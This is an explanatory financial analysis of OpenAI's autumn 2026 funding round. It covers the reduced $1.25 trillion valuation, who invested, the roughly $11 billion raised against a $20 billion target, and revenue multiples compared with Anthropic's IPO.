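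The mistaken reports of $70 billion in annualised revenue may have contributed to the first cut. A $1.4 trillion valuation is 20 times that figure but 28 times the correct $50 billion. Investors close to the company should have known not to trust the higher figure, although it came from one of them.

OpenAI settled for slightly more than investors had offered in September, so the price cut looks less like a collapse in demand than a failed attempt to get a higher price. The shortage of money is harder to reconcile with strong demand.

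#### Who was willing to invest?

Coatue, a US investment firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round. The state-backed fund MGX, which had co-led the March round, was likely to be among the biggest investors. Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to take part, according to the Financial Times, and OpenAI had talked to BlackRock.

The Emirati investors had a second interest in the deal, because it would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Amazon and Nvidia similarly invested in a customer in the March round. OpenAI would not be obliged to lease anything, so the deal would commit it to less than its $100 billion cloud contract with Amazon does. But some of the Emirati money may again have depended on their country's hope of selling computing capacity to OpenAI.

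OpenAI gave investors until 30 October to commit. Reuters had reported that OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic listed, because the two companies rely on similar investors. By 2 November it had about $11 billion, just over half of the reduced target.

OpenAI also planned to offer shares at the same valuation to family offices, which manage rich families' money, and to other wealthy individuals. The banks' clients had been keen in March, but this time a financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had expressed interest, though one adviser's clients are a small sample. The adviser also said there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

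These people may also have disliked having to wait to sell. If OpenAI lists in June 2027 with a standard 180-day lock-up, someone who invested in November 2026 could not sell until about December 2027. Buyers of Anthropic's IPO shares could generally sell the same day.

At the start of December the round was still open, and OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. The total was about $11 billion, the same as a month earlier. Over that month investors also learned that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, wrote that Anthropic's filings had "set the bar" for OpenAI. Anyone could now read Anthropic's accounts in detail, but not OpenAI's.

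#### How bad was the shortfall?

Investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided nearly as much money for OpenAI's shares in the autumn ($11 billion) as they had in March ($12 billion), and at a much higher price. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had supplied the other $110 billion of the $122 billion raised in March, but none of them was among the investors reported in October.

This comparison is more favourable to OpenAI than the headlines were, but the company still had to raise about $137 billion more by 2030 to carry out its plans. Ordinary private investors had now twice provided a little over $10 billion in a round, so OpenAI would need about a dozen more rounds of that size. That makes a listing, or another very large investment from a business partner, look more necessary than it did in May.

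The round was also less urgent than the headlines suggested. CNBC reported that OpenAI was presenting it to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, meaning money to fund the company until its listing. OpenAI still had plenty of cash, and the missing $9 billion would have paid for only about two months of its expected cash burn.

OpenAI could therefore sell fewer shares rather than lower the price again. Cutting the valuation to $1.1 trillion might have attracted more buyers, and on a $20 billion round existing owners would have given up only an extra 0.2% of the company. Yet OpenAI kept to $1.25 trillion for at least five weeks. As in June, it seems to have cared more about the valuation itself than about dilution. A lower valuation would also have given IPO investors a lower starting point for judging the share price a few months later.

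Investors' reluctance to buy at a $1.25 trillion valuation therefore does not show that OpenAI had missed its chance to list. In September they had offered to invest at $1.2 trillion, well above the $1 trillion Altman wanted from an IPO. But those offers were not commitments. When OpenAI asked for commitments, it got $11 billion, less than a fifth of the $60 billion it had considered raising from the public. Nobody knows whether a public offering would have raised the rest, because public investors never got the chance to order shares.

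### Was $1.25 trillion a high price?

Reports conflict on whether the $1.25 trillion was a pre-money or post-money valuation. CNBC said it excluded the new money, while HedgeCo.Net wrote that the Financial Times had called it post-money. CNBC's version is slightly more convincing because it comes from a report on the deal's terms and states explicitly what the figure excludes. However, the terms may have changed between the two reports.

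The difference hardly matters for a round this small. If OpenAI raises $20 billion, its post-money valuation will be $1.27 trillion by CNBC's account and $1.25 trillion by the other, and the new investors will own about 1.6% of the company either way.

The March post-money valuation of $852 billion and the autumn pre-money valuation cover roughly the same shares, so comparing them shows how much more investors were paying for each share. On CNBC's version, the price had risen by 47% in seven months, from about $688 a share to roughly $1,000. On the other version, it had risen by 44%.

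OpenAI's annualised revenue grew faster than that, from $24 billion to about $50 billion, so investors were paying less for each dollar of it.

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annualised revenue | $24 billion | About $50 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $730 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Post-money valuation | $852 billion | $1.27 trillion, if OpenAI raises $20 billion |
| Pre-money valuation divided by revenue | 30 | 25 |
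| Post-money valuation divided by revenue | 36 | 25 |

The autumn column uses CNBC's version, but both ratios still round to 25 using the other version. The post-money ratio fell further because the March figure included $122 billion of new money, and the autumn figure includes much less.

At the March ratio of 30 times revenue, OpenAI would have been worth about $1.5 trillion before the new money, which is what it reportedly thought it was worth in September. Its executives may have expected that ratio to last. Such ratios usually fall as a company grows, because investors have less future growth to pay for. OpenAI also expected to burn far more cash in 2026 than it had expected when it negotiated the March round, although this did not become public until December. A lower ratio therefore does not prove that investors had become less enthusiastic about AI.

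Anthropic is a useful comparison. Its latest available revenue figure covers a whole quarter, so the comparison uses third-quarter revenue multiplied by four for both companies, which is $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic was valued at about 22 times that revenue at its IPO price, and OpenAI's post-money valuation was about 32 times its revenue. Raising OpenAI's revenue by 40%, as a rough correction for the companies' different accounting methods, lowers its ratio to about 23.

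So on a fair comparison, OpenAI was probably asking for about the same price per dollar of revenue as Anthropic. An investor with money for only one of them could buy shares in Anthropic, which had published accounts and positive cash flow, and sell them on the Nasdaq the next morning. To compete, OpenAI would have needed to be cheaper or growing faster, but its revenue had stalled.
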